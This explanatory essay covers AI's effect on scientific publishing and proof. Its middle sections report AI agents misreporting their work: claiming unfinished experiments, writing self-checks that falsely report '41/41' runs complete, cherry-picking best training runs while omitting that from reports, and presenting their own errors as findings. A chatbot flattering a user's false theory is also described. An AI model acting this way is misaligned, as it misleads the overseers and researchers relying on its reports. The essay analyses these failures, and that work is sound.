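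In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three repositories that together cover the physical and mathematical sciences, biology and the social sciences.

To detect model use, the study compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. It counted a later abstract as model-assisted if its words were similar enough to those in the rewrites.

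They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula based on the length of sentences and words. They reversed its sign so that higher values mean more complex text:

$$\text{complexity} = 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.835$$

The formula measures how learned a text looks, not how difficult its ideas are. It gives "More pupils came to school when lessons started later" a score of −75.5 and "Postponing instructional commencement substantially improved institutional attendance" a score of 90.3, although the two sentences make much the same claim.

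Kusumegi and colleagues checked which preprints posted since 2023 had been published by a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of model use, but with a lower chance in model-assisted papers, even though the writing in these was more complex on average. The researchers found the same reversal when they counted participial clauses or promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

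If the style were only imitation, polish would be unrelated to quality, so the reversal needs a further explanation. Perhaps more complex prose is a sign that the model wrote more of the text. An author who has the model write everything may end up with more complex prose than one who asks for a few corrections, and may also have put less work into the research. Reviewers may also have recognised machine-like prose and marked it down regardless of the content.

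Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish a cause, because authors chose whether to use a model. Their detection method relied on abstracts and would miss text that an author had heavily edited. Publication by June 2024 is also a rough measure of quality, especially for a preprint posted that spring, although the results held after they controlled for month and field. Their data end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, so the relationship may have changed since.

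Researchers also posted 24 to 89% more papers once they seemed to be using a language model, depending on their field and background. Reviewers therefore have more papers to judge, while the wording has become a less reliable guide to their quality.

### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

Language models could help with the extra reviewing, but they may be more likely than human reviewers to overrate a paper. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 machine-written papers on the same topics. Because running experiments is expensive, the agent that wrote the machine papers predicted its results instead. The researchers capped each predicted improvement at the one reported in the matching human paper. The machine-written papers therefore looked like ordinary research but had no evidence behind their results.

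Three language-model reviewers gave machine-written papers with invented results higher average scores than human-written papers, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. They accepted 56 to 71% of the machine-written papers and 47 to 49% of the human ones. The reviewers did have some ability to distinguish good human papers from bad ones, since they predicted the conference's real decision on 100 human-written submissions 66 to 80% of the time.

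Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 10, with 3 ties. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that people judge better than the models. Annotators preferred a paper with invented results ten times, which suggests that human readers of a finished paper can also miss the fabrication.

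The model reviewers also scored papers about the failures and risks of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. This resembles their penalty for tentative wording.

### Carrying out research ideas

In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, experts judged a model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

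The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10. The table compares these scores with the ones the ideas had received before anyone tried them.

| Measure | Human ideas: before, after | Model's ideas: before, after |
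|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first and lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, but the final difference between the two groups wasn't significant on any of them when the researchers treated each idea as one observation. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but not whether they were worse than the human ones.

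Unequal effort might explain part of the drop, since researchers spent 113 hours on average on the human ideas and 94 on the model's. Changes to the experiments explain little of it. In six projects, a model's idea called for human judges, but the researcher used an automatic judge to save time and money. Leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusions.

Si and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what reviewers could see. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a model's idea would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Scores for the proposals were a poor guide to scores after execution, and the model's ideas that had seemed more exciting even tended to do worse.

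One of the model's ideas had an impressive name, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", but after seeing the results, a reviewer wrote that it brought no "marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with current ones.

### Sweeping theories from long conversations

An expert can find out in a hundred hours that a prompting method doesn't work, but someone without training who develops a theory with a chatbot may have no way of testing it. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, had asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics, which they called "chronoarithmics", and that it could break widely used encryption.

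Brooks asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether the ideas were real, and it kept reassuring him that they were. He eventually described them to Google's Gemini, which rated their chance of being true as close to zero. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, warned that a model asked to write a program to verify a claim will often cheat. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported a similar case, in which a man asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel and it encouraged him instead.

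These cases don't show how often such things happen, and the models involved are old. Brooks asked whether the theory was true, as a sensible reader of a confident text would, but the answers came from the same conversation that had produced it, so they gave him no independent check. Gemini's verdict was more useful, either because Gemini was a different model or because its conversation with him didn't include three weeks of agreement.

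### Open research problems

Professional scientists can set a much stricter test. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Their 15 problems included reducing the computing resources a quantum algorithm needs and finding the conditions in which a plasma theory fails. Nobody had published an answer to any of them, so the scientists listed conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. The AI agents received these conditions at the start, along with the original paper, its code and its data.

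Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, which looked for problems such as results that didn't match the records of the experiments. The description didn't match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. The table shows the results for five of the agents.

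| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Integrity conditions met | Scientists' other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 65% | 52% |

The score was zero partly because the test was strict. A paper with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 conditions would meet them all only about 3% of the time. Many failures also involved missing files, such as a dated plan or a training log. But 83 papers missed a scientific target, and reporting invented work is more serious than leaving out a file.

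GPT-6 Astra performed best but was also the judge, so its lead is less certain than the failures, which include all of its own papers. The integrity results still suggest rapid progress, since none of Claude Opus 5's papers passed and four by its successor, Opus 5.5, did.

Lee and colleagues read the work records for 64 of the papers and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything was finished, but based it on the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, and the agent relied on this precise figure in its later reviews, although the planned experiments were not all finished.

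In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed several targets, wrote the paper anyway and reported the shortfall in it. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to go back and try something else, but the model wrote up the disappointing result as a careful human author should.

### Reports that leave out what the agent knew

The research group Epoch AI found a clearer mismatch between an agent's knowledge and its prose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

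Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores differ slightly by chance, and kept the best ones. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report.

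The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or came from existing work. Owen and Bye observe that the reports weren't directly untrue, so checking each sentence might have found few errors. The test covered only one research problem, but it shows that an agent can have accurate doubts and still leave them out of its report. We would expect this if training rewards confident prose.

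Agents can also mistake their own errors for discoveries. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

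Newer models did better overall but had related weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that a model's own confidence may not identify its best work.

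Agents do better on shorter, more closely defined tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

### From failed olympiad proofs to checked theorems

Results in mathematics were similar in early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had leading models write proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experienced judges marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. Yet the models routinely claimed to have solved the problems.

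A common fault was to treat a pattern in small cases as a general rule. For example, $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, but when $n$ is 40 it equals 1,681, which is $41 \times 41$. A model that tested the first 20 cases and wrote "it follows that the expression is always prime" would be wrong, even though it would sound like a mathematician.

In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Words such as "clearly" have no effect, because the program accepts only steps it can verify.

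By late 2026, models had produced proofs of major results that passed this test. On November 24, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof passed Lean's check. The conjecture concerns many-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, a path of at most three edges joins any two corners. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who has long worked on the problem, announced the result in his blog post *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

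On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space with complex-number coordinates, every linear transformation keeps at least one line through the origin in place, although it may move points along that line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in a certain infinite-dimensional space, with a smaller closed space instead of a line. The paper constructs a transformation that keeps no such space in place. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal Claude model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

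### What the model contributes and what the checker contributes

An accepted proof reveals little about how reliable the model is. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of being a valid proof and the checker accepts only valid ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing an accepted proof, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one 99.3% of the time. The other attempts, nearly all of them wrong, might be just as well written. Someone who saw only the accepted proof could trust the theorem but would have no reason to trust the model's next unchecked argument.

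The model must have a great deal of mathematical ability, because the checker can't find proofs and typing symbols at random would never produce a valid five-page argument. The model deserves the credit for the discovery, even though the reason to believe the theorem comes mostly from the checker.

Other results show that models have become more reliable even without a checker to filter their output. In July 2025, a few months after the poor olympiad results, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people marked them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can mark. The test doesn't examine proofs, but a model that depended on thousands of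 lucky guesses couldn't score that high.

GPT-6 Astra, which was nearly perfect on one kind of expert problem, also wrote 15 of the papers in the test of open research problems, and none of them met the scientists' conditions. Training that rewards checked answers is a plausible reason for the difference. But the tasks also differ in length and in how clearly they define success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

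A checker verifies the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. If a formal version of the invariant subspace problem had left out the requirements for infinitely many dimensions and complex numbers, a quarter-turn of an ordinary flat plane would have counted as a counterexample, because it moves every line through the centre to a different line. The checker also doesn't assess a paper's prose claims about the importance of its result or its debt to earlier work.

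### Errors in human proofs

Human mathematicians also write confident arguments with gaps in them. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and hardly anyone has read all of it. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to produce a version that a computer could check. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

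The theorem still held, which suggests that the human authors were right to be confident in the conclusion even though some steps were wrong. Specialists often know which parts of an argument they could repair. But a reader couldn't have found the faulty steps from the prose, which had been published in journals and used for decades.

Checking a known argument this way is also becoming easier. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 built a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, so the model had a human argument to work from.

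### Fields without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Reviewers sometimes accept wrong claims, and these make up a larger share of what they accept when most of the claims they receive are wrong. The table shows how many of the accepted claims would be correct if a reviewer accepted 90% of correct claims.

| Share of wrong claims the reviewer accepts | If 10% of submitted claims are correct | If 1% are correct |
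|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect checker) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |

A model can make thousands of bad attempts without misleading anyone if the checker is perfect. But if a reviewer accepts one in ten of the wrong claims, half of the accepted claims are wrong even in the better case, and generating more attempts produces more accepted errors along with more discoveries. Models that write every attempt in the same assured style make the reviewer's job harder, because the wording no longer helps to distinguish right claims from wrong ones.

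Programs can still check parts of an empirical paper. They could compare each reported number with the record of the experiment, which would have caught many of the 85 papers whose figures contradicted the evidence. For the twelve schools, a program could recalculate attendance before and after the later start and reject a report that presented a fall as a rise. It couldn't show whether the later start caused the difference, since a mild winter or a new bus route might also have affected attendance. For that, a researcher would need a comparison group or, ideally, an experiment that randomly assigned schools to start later.

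That kind of check costs far more than producing the claim. Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each review. Each idea took an average of 103 hours and about four reviews to test, which cost nearly $2,900 before computing costs. A model can write hundreds of ideas for less than that, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. Reviewers' first impressions were a poor guide in that study, and Hong found that models favoured their own work even when a person had done better. So a laboratory that can afford to test only ten ideas out of a thousand has no cheap and reliable way to pick them.
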